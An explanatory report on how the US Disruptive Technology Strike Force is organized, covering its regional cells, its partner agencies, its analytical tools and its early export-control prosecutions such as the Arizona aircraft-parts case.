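# How the US Disruptive Technology Strike Force is organized: regional cells, partner agencies and expansion

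## What the Strike Force is and who leads it

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force is a joint effort by the US Justice and Commerce Departments to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring advanced American technology, including AI chips. The two departments launched it on 16 February 2023 with a joint press release, *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (Department of Justice, 2023). It is organized into cells, local teams of prosecutors and investigators from several agencies. Each cell belongs to a US Attorney's Office, which prosecutes federal crimes in one of the country's 94 federal judicial districts. Analysts in Washington support all the cells. The Strike Force began with 14 cells and had 17 by the end of 2024.

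### Export controls and how the government enforces them

Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain users, without a government license. The Strike Force deals mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules for these items, grants the licenses and employs its own investigators. According to the New York Law Journal's *In the ‘Strike Zone’*, whether a sale needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will use it for.

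A US seller needs a license to ship a server full of advanced AI chips to China. Since November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has also required a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that somebody will pass the chips on. This added requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the government receives certain reports. Whether a seller can legally ship the same server without a license therefore depends on the destination and the buyer.

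People who want to get around such a rule usually lie about one or the other. In charges described in the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors allege that the owner of a California technology company used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to move more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China. In a second server case, described in the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors.

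The government can respond with a criminal prosecution, which only the Justice Department can bring. A conviction can carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS also has three main administrative tools, which it can use on its own authority without going to criminal court.

The fine is the most familiar of these. Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that the maximum is twice the value of the unlawful transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. The maximum for a $300 million shipment would be $600 million. Peters nonetheless called the penalties too weak to deter. He also reported a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, over illegal exports to a company on the Entity List. This is BIS's list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send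 controlled items without a license. The settlement was the statutory maximum, which implies unlawful sales of about $126 million.

Adding names to the Entity List is an enforcement tool. BIS's enforcement staff nominate candidates, and they had made more than 20 nominations under the Strike Force for parties involved in China's AI and quantum programs (Axelrod, 2024, *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*). The remaining tool is the temporary denial order, which lasts for a limited, renewable period. It bars anyone BIS names from exporting or receiving items covered by the agency's rules (law firm Steptoe, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Year in Review*).

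An early case from Arizona shows how the two routes differ. Axelrod (2023) announced in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* that he had signed a denial order that morning against a Florida company, a Russian airline, a freight forwarder in the Maldives and two Russian nationals living in Florida, for diverting civilian aircraft parts to Russia. Prosecutors announced criminal charges against the two Russians the same day, 16 May 2023. The order took away export privileges at once, including those of companies abroad that US police could not easily reach. The two Russians were sentenced in April 2025, one to 70 months and the other to two years, according to the New York Law Journal.

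Two statutes supply most of the Strike Force's legal basis. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes violations of the dual-use export rules. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 punishes violations of restrictions that a President imposes under a declared national emergency, such as a ban on dealing with a sanctioned company. Prosecutors also use other laws. Steptoe found charges under the 2018 act in only two of the first five Strike Force cases; the others relied on offenses such as smuggling, wire fraud and theft of trade secrets.

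### The launch, the countries and the technologies

Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General and the Justice Department's second-ranking official, announced the Strike Force in a speech at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London. The timing had much to do with new export rules. In 2022, BIS had restricted a wide range of exports to Russia and then imposed controls on certain semiconductor and supercomputer technology, as the law firm WSGR recounted the month of the speech. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks on Disruptive Technologies*, she promised to enforce the chip controls vigorously and introduced the Strike Force as part of that promise.

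The two departments named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as examples of the adversaries they had in mind. They listed five fields of technology:

- supercomputing, including exascale computing (machines that perform at least a billion billion calculations a second)
- artificial intelligence
- advanced manufacturing equipment and materials
- quantum computing
- biosciences

They worried that a hostile state could use such technology to design and test weapons, make faster or more accurate military decisions, or break codes and build unbreakable ones. They also mentioned mass surveillance. The cases have covered a narrower range of countries than the announcement did. The New York Law Journal found that every prosecution up to September 2025 involved China, Iran or Russia as the destination, and more than half involved Russia.

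"Disruptive technology" has no precise legal definition. Monaco described it as "innovations fueling the next generation of military and national security capabilities", which could cover almost any technology with a military use, and Steptoe noted that the scope was not clearly defined. Axelrod later included hypersonics, which were not on the launch list, and the aircraft parts in the Arizona case are hard to place in any of the five fields.

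The phrase "disruptive technology" is better understood as a statement of priorities than as a legal category. Nobody is charged with exporting a "disruptive technology". Prosecutors have to prove a breach of a particular law, and BIS has to point to a particular rule. Officials can change the priorities without changing any law. Monaco did so a year after the launch, when she made AI a top focus of the Strike Force, as Compliance Week reported.

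### Why two departments lead it

The Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) and the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Enforcement were to lead the Strike Force together. At the launch, Matthew Olsen and Matthew Axelrod, respectively, held these posts. NSD's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section works on export prosecutions, while the Assistant Secretary leads the agents and enforcement analysts at BIS.

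The work requires both departments. BIS knows the export rules and the trade, and it can punish companies administratively, including with denial orders, which prosecutors cannot issue. But it needs the Justice Department to bring the criminal cases that can send people to prison.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows the handover between Commerce and the Justice Department. According to the departments' joint statement (Department of Commerce, 2026), Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after noticing signs that AI chips might have been diverted. In May 2025 its investigators asked the chipmaker Nvidia for sales records, and in June BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead on the criminal side. The statement doesn't mention the Strike Force, so the case is evidence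 only of why the departments need each other.

John Eisenberg has headed NSD since 5 June 2025, and David Peters holds the Commerce post. They presumably also co-lead the Strike Force, since the role was attached to their offices in 2023, but that does not confirm it. Axelrod's official biography at the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the co-leadership among his duties. The Department of Justice's *John A. Eisenberg, Assistant Attorney General for National Security*, updated in June 2026, lists the sections he leads but not the co-leadership, and Peters did not mention the Strike Force in his written testimony that February.

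### The seven lines of work

The Department of Justice's launch announcement listed seven lines of work. The departments did not divide them between the cells and Washington, but later speeches and events show roughly who does what.

1. Investigating and prosecuting criminal violations of export laws falls mainly to the cells. Olsen, in *Assistant Attorney General for National Security Matthew G. Olsen Delivers Remarks*, gave this as the reason for setting them up. Trial attorneys from NSD in Washington assist.
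2. Strengthening administrative enforcement falls mainly to Washington. The evidence may come from a local investigation, but in the Arizona case it was the Assistant Secretary who signed the order.
3. Partnerships with the private sector fall to both. Axelrod described a program in which 40 research institutions each had a contact agent from the local BIS field office, while the national leaders spoke to companies and universities at larger events.
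4. Work with other countries falls mainly to Washington. Monaco, in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks*, thanked NSD and the Commerce Department for leading the US delegation at a summit with Japan and South Korea.
5. Using data analytics and intelligence to build investigations falls to both. An interagency team of analysts looks for gaps in enforcement and helps set priorities, and the cells do the investigating.
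6. Training field offices is a job for Washington, with the cells as the audience. At a Phoenix summit in February 2024, which the Department of Justice's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Strike Force One-Year Summit* covers, NSD hosted a closed day of case studies and technology briefings for law enforcement. The cells contributed too, with reports on their first year.
7. Closer ties with the intelligence agencies fall mainly to Washington, where the head of NSD is the Justice Department's primary liaison to them.

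The third line appears to have weakened since. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also reports a slowdown in government-led training and outreach. Both concern export controls in general, so they are indirect evidence about the Strike Force.

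### Whether it has a statute, budget or staff of its own

No public document settles this, but the available evidence suggests that the Strike Force has none of the three and coordinates people the agencies already employ.

The departments cited no founding statute when they launched the Strike Force, and the powers its members use belong to their own agencies, so officials could presumably end it as easily as they began it. In February 2025, Attorney General Pamela Bondi disbanded a similar interagency group, Task Force KleptoCapture, which enforced sanctions and export restrictions against Russia, according to the New York Law Journal. The Strike Force was still operating later that year.

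The strike force appears to draw on existing government staff. In its launch announcement, the Department of Justice said it would "bring together experts throughout government" and did not mention new hires. Breaking Defense's *New ‘strike force’ tasked with safeguarding US tech* quotes Monaco as envisioning "pooling our experts", including prosecutors and technology specialists. Some agencies may still have created positions for the strike force without announcing them.

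The Strike Force's funding is harder to trace. Peters put funding for all of BIS's export enforcement at $87 million in fiscal year 2025, with no separate figure for the Strike Force, and the other agencies pay for their own people. The agencies may have a shared budget, but there is no public evidence of one. Without one, Strike Force cases have to compete with each agency's other work for investigators' time. Axelrod said that every investigation his own agents took on was an implicit choice not to pursue others.

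## The regional cells and what each agency contributes

The Strike Force started in 12 metropolitan regions with 14 US Attorney's Offices, the Department of Justice said at the launch. The numbers differ because the New York and Washington regions each span two federal judicial districts, and every district has its own US Attorney. The Southern District of New York includes Manhattan and the Bronx, while the Eastern District covers Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island. In the Washington region, one office serves the District of Columbia and another serves eastern Virginia.

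| Region | US Attorney's Office |
|---|---|
| Atlanta | Northern District of Georgia |
| Boston | District of Massachusetts |
| Chicago | Northern District of Illinois |
| Dallas | Northern District of Texas |
| Houston | Southern District of Texas |
| Los Angeles | Central District of California |
| Miami | Southern District of Florida |
| New York City | Southern District of New York; Eastern District of New York |
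| Phoenix | District of Arizona |
| Portland, Oregon | District of Oregon |
| San Jose | Northern District of California |
| Washington, D.C. | District of Columbia; Eastern District of Virginia |

The department named only the city for the other ten regions, so the table gives that city's district. These districts are much larger than the cities. The Phoenix cell, for example, belongs to an office that covers all of Arizona. Olsen counted 14 local cells in May 2023, which means New York and Washington have two each.

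### What changes when the team belongs to a prosecutor's office

In a regional cell, a prosecutor can take part in an investigation from the start, which mainly helps agents gather evidence. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, prosecutors bring grand jury subpoenas, search warrants, wiretaps, court orders for stored electronic data, and pen registers, which record whom a phone or account contacts. Agents who investigate by themselves and go to a prosecutor only when they think the case is finished have to do without these tools or ask for help each time.

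A prosecutor who joins early can also tell the agents what evidence the case still lacks. In export cases this is often proof of intent. The government has to show that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal, but not that the defendant knew which rule it broke. Emails in which a buyer discusses hiding the destination are good evidence of this knowledge, and agents usually need a court's permission to get them.

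Prosecutors already worked closely with agents on big export cases before 2023. The Eastern District of New York's file number for Nikolaos Bogonikolos, one of the first Strike Force defendants, begins with 2019, so the office had apparently opened a file about four years before it charged him. The cells probably make such cooperation more regular, since the same people can work together on one case after another. There is no public account of how often members meet or whether they share an office.

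### The five original members

The US Attorney's Office runs the grand jury, a panel of citizens that can compel documents and testimony and decides whether to indict. The office depends on other agencies for most of the investigating.

The office also can't bring export charges on its own authority, so a cell is less independent than its local base suggests. The *National Security* chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors requires express approval from NSD, or from someone more senior, before anyone starts a prosecution under the Export Control Reform Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The office has to consult NSD's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section much earlier, including before it opens a grand jury investigation, obtains a search warrant or makes an arrest. It has to consult the section again before it declines a prosecution, drops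 a count or files a plea agreement.

Smuggling and wire fraud are not on the list of offenses that always need approval, but if such a case affects national security, the office must still consult the section, including on whether approval is necessary. If controlled goods are about to leave the country and there is no time to ask first, the US Attorney may do whatever is necessary to stop them, which often means seizing the shipment.

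NSD supplies supervision and specialist lawyers. Its head has authority over a national security case from its start through any appeal, and in several of the early cases a trial attorney from the export section worked alongside the local prosecutors. The section also controls how local offices seek secret information, because they must contact it before approaching an intelligence agency about a case. NSD can assign a prosecution to its own lawyers, but the rules ordinarily leave it to the local office. NSD has no field agents, so it too relies on the investigating agencies.

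BIS knows whether an item needed a license and whether anyone applied for one. It also sees the declarations that exporters file with the government. Its agents can issue administrative subpoenas, detain shipments and check on recipients abroad. BIS cannot prosecute, but its agents can take part directly in a criminal case. For example, Maher, a BIS agent, swore to the facts against an alleged exporter in *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint*.

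The FBI contributes counterintelligence experience and what Nixon Peabody calls its national security authorities, which include court-approved surveillance of suspected foreign agents. It also has offices abroad, and its staff in Paris and the Netherlands helped in the Bogonikolos case, according to *Founder and President of European Defense Conglomerate Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2023). The FBI doesn't license exports, so investigators checked the Commerce Department's database to establish that Bogonikolos had no licenses, according to FBI agent Milan's *Affidavit and Complaint in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant*.

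Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security. Like BIS, it can issue administrative subpoenas. Its agents investigate exports of both dual-use goods and arms, which the State Department licenses. An HSI agent's affidavit, published by the Department of Justice, describes undercover communications with suspects and the power to carry out searches and swear criminal complaints. Customs and Border Protection, whose officers inspect cargo, is part of the same department. HSI depends on BIS to issue denial orders and on prosecutors to bring charges.

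These contributions overlap a good deal. In a Brooklyn case described in the Department of Justice's *Canadian National Sentenced*, BIS, HSI and the FBI all investigated the same scheme.

### From lead to charge

No single public document describes how a case proceeds from start to finish. The Justice Department's rules cover charging in detail and BIS's regulations cover denial orders, but outsiders have to infer much of the rest from individual cases.

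1. A lead arrives (inferred). It may come from a company, a suspicious shipment or the analysts in Washington. In one of the first cases, a technology company checked its network logs after an engineer resigned and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material.
2. One or more agencies take charge (inferred). BIS and the FBI led the Arizona case jointly, while the FBI investigated the case about graphite for Iran. The FBI seems a natural lead where foreign intelligence or stolen secrets are involved, and BIS where the question is a missing license, but the public rules don't assign cases this way. If a lead reaches NSD first, its head has to notify the US Attorney in the relevant district as soon as possible. That part is official policy.
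3. The agencies investigate (partly documented). The manual specifies when prosecutors must consult NSD. It doesn't explain how the agencies divide the interviews, searches and undercover work.
4. Officials choose between criminal and administrative action (mostly inferred). Weak proof of intent presumably favors a fine from BIS, since a criminal case needs that proof. They can also do both. The manual requires consultation with NSD before a US Attorney's Office declines a case, but no public document explains who settles a disagreement between the prosecutors and BIS.
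5. Prosecutors bring the charge (documented). NSD approves it if the law requires, and a grand jury then votes on the indictment. Prosecutors can make an arrest on a sworn complaint first and seek the indictment afterward.
6. BIS may issue a temporary denial order (documented, except for the timing). It has to show that a violation is "imminent", which can mean either that one is about to happen or that future violations are likely. It doesn't have to hold a hearing first.

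The Bureau of Industry and Security has continued to issue temporary denial orders under the current administration. Its *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2025) names Kirill Gordei of Florida, along with a logistics company at his address and companies abroad. Maher swore the criminal affidavit in the same case.

### The Arizona case

From May 2022, Oleg Patsulya and Vasilii Besedin, Russian nationals living near Miami, took orders from Russian airlines for American aircraft parts, mainly brake assemblies for the Boeing 737. They tried to buy the parts in the United States while hiding the parts' destination. Exporting them to Russia required a license after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

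On 8 September 2022 the two men traveled to Arizona to close a deal with a supplier. They told the company, in person and in writing, that the brakes were for Turkey. The trip is presumably why prosecutors in Phoenix could bring a case against two men from Florida. The supplier then stopped responding for over a month and never delivered the brakes, according to *Landing in prison* (2023), an account based on the case file by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

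They then bought brakes elsewhere, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to intervene. On 29 November 2022, according to its *Order Temporarily Denying Export Privileges* (2023), BIS detained two brake assemblies bound for a freight forwarder in the Maldives. It detained another shipment on 3 January 2023. On 22 February, six days after the Strike Force's launch, it carried out a check at the forwarder. Officials asked about five shipments and found that four had gone on to Russia, but they could not determine where the fifth had gone.

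Patsulya and Besedin were still emailing BIS agents in late April to try to get their brakes back. On 11 May, BIS agent Justin Kent met them at a customs office in Phoenix. The Insider reports that they came voluntarily, expecting him to sort out the shipment. Kent asked them to complete a declaration about the export bans, and they assured him that the brakes were not going to Russia or Belarus. Officers then arrested them.

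Five days later, prosecutors unsealed a four-count indictment for conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act and money laundering offenses. BIS issued the parallel denial order the same day, for 180 days with the option to renew.

Such an order mainly warns other people to stop dealing with those it names, and it won't necessarily stop a determined smuggler. Two of the airlines Patsulya approached, Rossiya and Pobeda, were already under denial orders. He discussed the order against Pobeda with one of the airline's representatives.

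Both men pleaded guilty to the export conspiracy in 2024, and Patsulya also admitted conspiracy to launder money. Besedin received his two-year sentence in December 2024, though the New York Law Journal wrongly dates it to April. Patsulya received his 70-month sentence on 2 April 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Leader of Export Control Evasion Scheme Sentenced to 70 Months in Prison*. He also had to forfeit about $4.58 million, the amount Russian airlines had sent to his company's American accounts through Turkey. The forfeited assets included a luxury car and a boat.

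Many offices worked on the case, although it had only two defendants. The Phoenix offices of BIS and the FBI led it, with help from BIS in Boston, the FBI and US Marshals in Miami, and HSI and customs officers in Phoenix. An NSD attorney joined the Arizona prosecutors. The US Attorney's Office in southern Florida also assisted, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian Nationals Admit to Illegally Sending Controlled Aviation Technology to Russia*. Arizona's US Attorney, Gary Restaino, called the case a textbook example of a strike force at work. The Strike Force shares credit for it with Task Force KleptoCapture, which was also involved.

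### The five cases of May 2023

The Arizona prosecution was one of five that officials announced on 16 May 2023, each from a different district. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Five Cases as Part of Recently Launched Disruptive Technology* (2023) summarizes the cases, and *First Cases from DOJ's Disruptive Technology Strike Force Cover Export Control Evasion* (2023), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, sets out the charges.

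| District | What prosecutors alleged | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Patsulya and Besedin procured aircraft parts for Russian airlines | Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act; money laundering offenses |
| Eastern New York | Bogonikolos, who ran defense companies in Greece and the Netherlands, bought military and quantum technology for Russia | Wire fraud conspiracy; smuggling |
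| Southern New York | Xiangjiang Qiao, an employee of a sanctioned Chinese company, arranged to supply Iran with graphite used in missiles | Sanctions evasion; bank fraud; money laundering |
| Central California | Liming Li, a software engineer, stole source code for manufacturing software and marketed it to Chinese companies | Theft of trade secrets |
| Northern California | Weibao Wang, a former Apple engineer, stole source code for self-driving cars | Theft of trade secrets |

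The charges are more varied than the phrase "export enforcement" implies. Li's technology was subject to export controls, but prosecutors charged him with theft, which doesn't require them to prove that anything left the country. Qiao's case was linked to the United States through the banking system. An account he allegedly opened in a front company's name received two transfers from an American bank, totaling over $15,000.

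Steptoe counts two cases with charges under the Export Control Reform Act, but strictly only one of them, the Arizona case, includes such a charge. The complaint in the other, against Bogonikolos, contains only the two counts in the table and cites the act to explain why the alleged smuggling was illegal. The separate charges under the act appear in a December 2022 indictment of other alleged members of the same Russian procurement network.

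The dates of the five cases give little support to Olsen's claim that they showed the Strike Force could accelerate investigations. Steptoe noted that the investigations generally predated the Strike Force. Agents searched Wang's home in June 2018, almost five years before the announcement, and Wang bought a one-way ticket to China that evening and left before midnight. In the Arizona case, BIS detained the first brakes 11 weeks before the launch. The new structure may have sped up the final steps, but how much is unclear from these cases.

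These cases show how far a local cell's reach depends on other countries. Officials reported four arrests, but Wang and Qiao were in China. Police had arrested Bogonikolos in Paris, and he spent eight months in detention in France while facing extradition, according to Greek Reporter.

### Where the design can fail

Several agencies can investigate the same illegal export. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes a system spread across different licensing and enforcement agencies. The Strike Force did not change their powers. Two agencies could pursue the same suspect without knowing about each other's investigation, or each could wait for the other to act. A shared prosecutor makes both problems less likely but can't give orders to BIS, the FBI or HSI, whose agents answer to their own superiors.

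Timing is a related problem. A denial order is public and sets out much of the evidence, so issuing it early could warn suspects and damage the criminal case, while waiting could let more goods through. In Arizona, five and a half months passed between the first detained shipment and the order, and exports to the Maldives forwarder apparently continued for at least three of those months. BIS may have needed the time to gather evidence, since it didn't inspect the forwarder until February.

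Smuggling schemes also cross district boundaries. Patsulya and Besedin lived in the Miami cell's district, so Miami could perhaps have taken the case instead of Phoenix. Bogonikolos allegedly bought from companies in Florida and California, but prosecutors in Brooklyn charged him, citing communications and money transfers that passed through their district. Under Justice Department rules, the district with venue (the legal right to hold the trial) normally prosecutes, but that doesn't help much when several districts have venue. NSD supervises all of them and is best placed to choose among them, though the manual gives no procedure for doing so.

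The original 14 offices left 80 of the country's 94 districts without a cell. Those districts can still bring export cases. Connecticut did so in October 2022, before the Strike Force existed, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Arrests*. In Kansas, which also has no cell, an aviation executive received 32 months in prison for exports to Russia, according to AVweb's *Avionics Exec Sentenced In Russia Export Case*. Every US Attorney's Office must have a national security coordinator with a top secret clearance. But districts without cells lack a standing team, so a lead there may depend more on whether a local agent or prosecutor knows export law. No public figures appear to compare districts with and without cells, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

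## How analysts and intelligence support the cells

A cell can investigate an illegal export only if somebody notices it, and the number of exports makes that difficult. In December 2024, Axelrod said that BIS had about 150 enforcement agents and 40 analysts. The United States made more than 32 million exports of dual-use items in 2021, or about 213,000 for each agent (850 every working day) and 800,000 for each analyst.

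These ratios mix figures from different years and leave out the FBI and HSI agents who also investigate exports. Most of the 32 million exports were presumably legal. But no agency could inspect shipments at that rate, so analysts help decide which ones agents should investigate.

### Staffing and workload

BIS's enforcement unit had 247 positions in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. It grew to 299 positions, with $122 million in funding, in fiscal year 2026, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). The positions include analysts and other staff as well as agents. Kessler, who heads BIS, asked Congress for 669 positions and $301 million for fiscal year 2027 because enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

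According to BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a field agent had 23 cases on average, while FBI and HSI agents doing similar work had 6 to 10. Elsewhere, the document gives the load as 26 cases and 19 further leads. BIS wanted 193 more agents to bring its caseload down to the FBI and HSI level, but that increase would barely be enough. If 150 agents have 23 cases each, there are 3,450 cases, and 343 agents would still have about 10 each, the top of the FBI and HSI range. If the 150 agents start with 26 cases each, the larger staff would have more than 11 each, which is above that range.

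The 2027 request favors agents over analysts. BIS asked for 290 more agents but only 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That is about five new agents for each of the other positions, compared with the roughly four agents per analyst that Axelrod described. This may not matter much at first, since agents already had leads they hadn't turned into cases, and the harder task is choosing the right ones to pursue.

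It is hard to tell how many people BIS needs. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS told the auditors that it had used a staffing model for an assessment in March 2024, but the material it gave them did not include the model.

### What is public about the headquarters analysts

According to Olsen, the headquarters analysts "identify gaps in enforcement" and set priorities. He didn't give an example, but suppose three cells each have a small case involving one suspicious order, and the buyer in all three is the same Hong Kong company. Analysts who can see all three cases might recognize a smuggling network and suggest that one cell take the lead.

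Officials have described the team in different ways. Olsen spoke of data analysts. *FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce’s Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), a notice to banks from BIS and the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), calls it an "interagency intelligence cell". Axelrod later described an effort organized out of the agencies' headquarters, which may mean that the analysts stay at their own agencies instead of sharing an office. Some may work outside Washington, because in remarks published by BIS (2024) he counted analysts among the people at the Strike Force's local sites.

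The departments have not said how many analysts there are, who manages them or what software they use. They also have not published the rules for sharing classified material among the agencies or with the cells.

More is public about BIS's own analysts. According to BIS's *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)*, one of the office's divisions develops leads and helps field offices with their cases. Another chooses which foreign recipients officials should check, either before BIS grants a license or after the goods ship. A third collects intelligence on foreign buyers for licensing decisions. Analysts must be eligible for the highest-level security clearances. The office probably supplies BIS's share of the headquarters team, but it serves all of BIS's licensing and enforcement work, so its staff can't all be counted as Strike Force staff.

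The same distinction applies to the tools that officials mention alongside the Strike Force:

| Tool | What it does | Whose tool it is |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters analysts | Find gaps in enforcement and set priorities | The Strike Force's |
| Disruptive Technology Protection Network | Connects US enforcement agencies with those of Japan and South Korea | Built on the Strike Force |
| Review of bank reports | Looks for payments linked to illegal exports | BIS's, for all its enforcement work |
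| Commerce Screening System | Checks foreign parties to license applications against intelligence | BIS's, for all license applications |
| Priority measure | Tracks how many cases and leads concern BIS's main priorities | BIS's, for all its enforcement work |

### Export filings and bank reports

Analysts probably look for leads in the declarations that exporters file with the government, since BIS has access to them. Official descriptions of the Strike Force don't mention the declarations. The Department of Justice referred more broadly to data analytics and "all-source intelligence", which combines public and secret information. An exporter who wants to hide the destination can lie in the declaration. An analyst then has to notice something else, such as a small freight forwarder that suddenly receives a lot of aircraft brakes.

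It is also unclear how advanced the data analytics are. At the launch, Monaco promised "21st century data analytics". Nineteen months later, Axelrod said BIS had "some" tools and was working on more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). He said the problem was funding. He was talking about BIS, and the other agencies may have better tools.

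Banks handle payments for exports but don't see the shipments. A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN if it has reason to suspect that a transaction involves a crime, including an attempt to evade export controls. FinCEN and BIS asked banks to put a standard code in reports about export control evasion so analysts could find them. One code covers exports to Russia, and another, introduced in November 2023, covers the rest of the world.

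The two agencies also gave banks a list of warning signs, such as a buyer who pays far more than the market price, a buyer whose phone number is from a country other than the destination, or a payment that is rerouted through another country at the last minute. The notice has a section on the Strike Force and lists technologies for banks to watch for, including AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

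By December 2024, BIS analysts had reviewed more than 1,400 reports containing one of the codes and acted on more than 160, or roughly one in nine. Axelrod explained that "acting" on a report could mean any of these things:

- sending agents a new lead
- advancing an existing case
- preparing a proposal to add someone to the Entity List

This figure doesn't measure convictions, since none of these steps requires a criminal charge. An existing case might have succeeded without the bank's report, and several reports could concern the same scheme. The remaining reports may still be useful, since an analyst might return to one when the same company appears again. BIS hasn't published how many reports led to charges or penalties, which one would need to know to judge how much they help.

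### Intelligence and license applications

BIS built the Commerce Screening System with the National Security Agency and began using it in October 2024. The system compares every foreign party to a license application with certain intelligence records. Previously, staff did this by hand for about 800 of the roughly 40,000 applications each year. In its first two months, the system screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420, about one in 17, for a closer look. A licensing officer reviews the intelligence on each flagged application before deciding whether to approve it.

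BIS's *Export Enforcement* for 2024 lists the system among improvements to the agency's own enforcement program, separately from the Strike Force's results. The system probably helps the cells only indirectly, because someone smuggling AI chips usually doesn't apply for a license, so there is no application to screen. A buyer who raises concerns in one application might turn up later in an illegal deal, but BIS has not described using the system that way.

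Sharing intelligence between agencies can be difficult even in routine licensing. BIS writes reports on how risky foreign buyers are and keeps them on a classified website. Officials from the Defense and Energy Departments told GAO that only a few of their staff could access the site. The Energy Department sometimes didn't know a report existed. GAO did not examine the Strike Force. Its analysts may have better access, but they also have to work across agencies.

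### Tips from companies

BIS encourages companies to report both other companies' violations and their own. According to BIS's *Export Enforcement* for 2023, if a company's tip about another company leads to enforcement action, BIS will count it in the reporting company's favor if that company later breaks the rules. BIS also warned that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor when setting a penalty.

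Axelrod said BIS found that significant disclosures rose by nearly 70% from the 18 months before the change in disclosure policy to the 18 months after. Companies were also dealing with many new export rules in those years, so the policy may not explain the whole increase.

BIS credits the Strike Force with at least one penalty that resulted from a company's disclosure. TE Connectivity, an electronics company, reported making unauthorized exports to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programs, and BIS fined it $5.8 million. BIS described the goods as "low-level items", so the case is a better example of self-reporting than of the Strike Force protecting advanced technology.

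BIS also sends information to companies. In 2024, it sent US companies more than 40 letters identifying foreign parties that might divert their goods. A company that receives a letter can refuse the next order from a party it names and report the order to BIS.

### Parts from Ukraine and the network in Asia

When American parts turn up in Russian weapons, investigators can try to trace how they got there. The manufacturer may be able to use a serial number to identify the distributor that bought a part. The distributor's records may show the next buyer, and investigators can continue from buyer to buyer until they find someone who lied about the destination. This takes time and can't recover the technology, but it may expose a supplier who is still in business.

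Olsen and Axelrod visited Kyiv in the autumn of 2023 and saw missiles and drones recovered from the front. According to the Justice Department's *Readout of Assistant Attorney General Matthew G. Olsen’s Trip to Kyiv*, they and their Ukrainian counterparts discussed how Ukraine could help by sharing information and forensic methods. The following year, Axelrod announced more outreach to the makers and distributors of goods found on the battlefield, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *BIS Enforcement Chief Rolls Out New Actions* (2024).

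Ukraine has also given evidence directly to the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), the investigative arm of the Defense Department's Inspector General, which joined the Strike Force in 2024. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Evidence of Western technologies found in russian weaponry* describes a meeting at which Ukrainian experts provided photographs, serial numbers and manufacturers' names for parts from Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones. The ministry doesn't mention the Strike Force, so it is unclear whether the material reached a cell.

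The connection with Japan and South Korea is more formal. At Camp David in August 2023, the leaders of the three countries agreed to connect the Strike Force with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts. Olsen and Axelrod hosted the first summit of the resulting Disruptive Technology Protection Network in Washington in April 2024. The delegations signed two memoranda of intent on cooperation and information sharing, according to the Justice Department's *Readout of Disruptive Technology Protection Network Summit*. They also presented recent cases and explained their legal powers to each other.

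A network like this could help when a shipment passes through several countries, because each government sees only part of the route. Axelrod said in December 2024 that the teams had met regularly since the summit, most recently the week before. BIS still listed the network among its partnerships in June 2025. None of these accounts attributes a particular arrest or seizure to the network.

### BIS's measure of its priorities

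BIS also tracks whether its agents and analysts are working on its priorities. A case counts as a priority if it involves a technology, user or use on the agency's internal lists, which include the Strike Force's technologies, foreign military and intelligence agencies, and uses such as weapons of mass destruction. Axelrod reported that the share of cases that were priorities rose from 70% to more than 85% in a year, and that the share for leads was over 95%.

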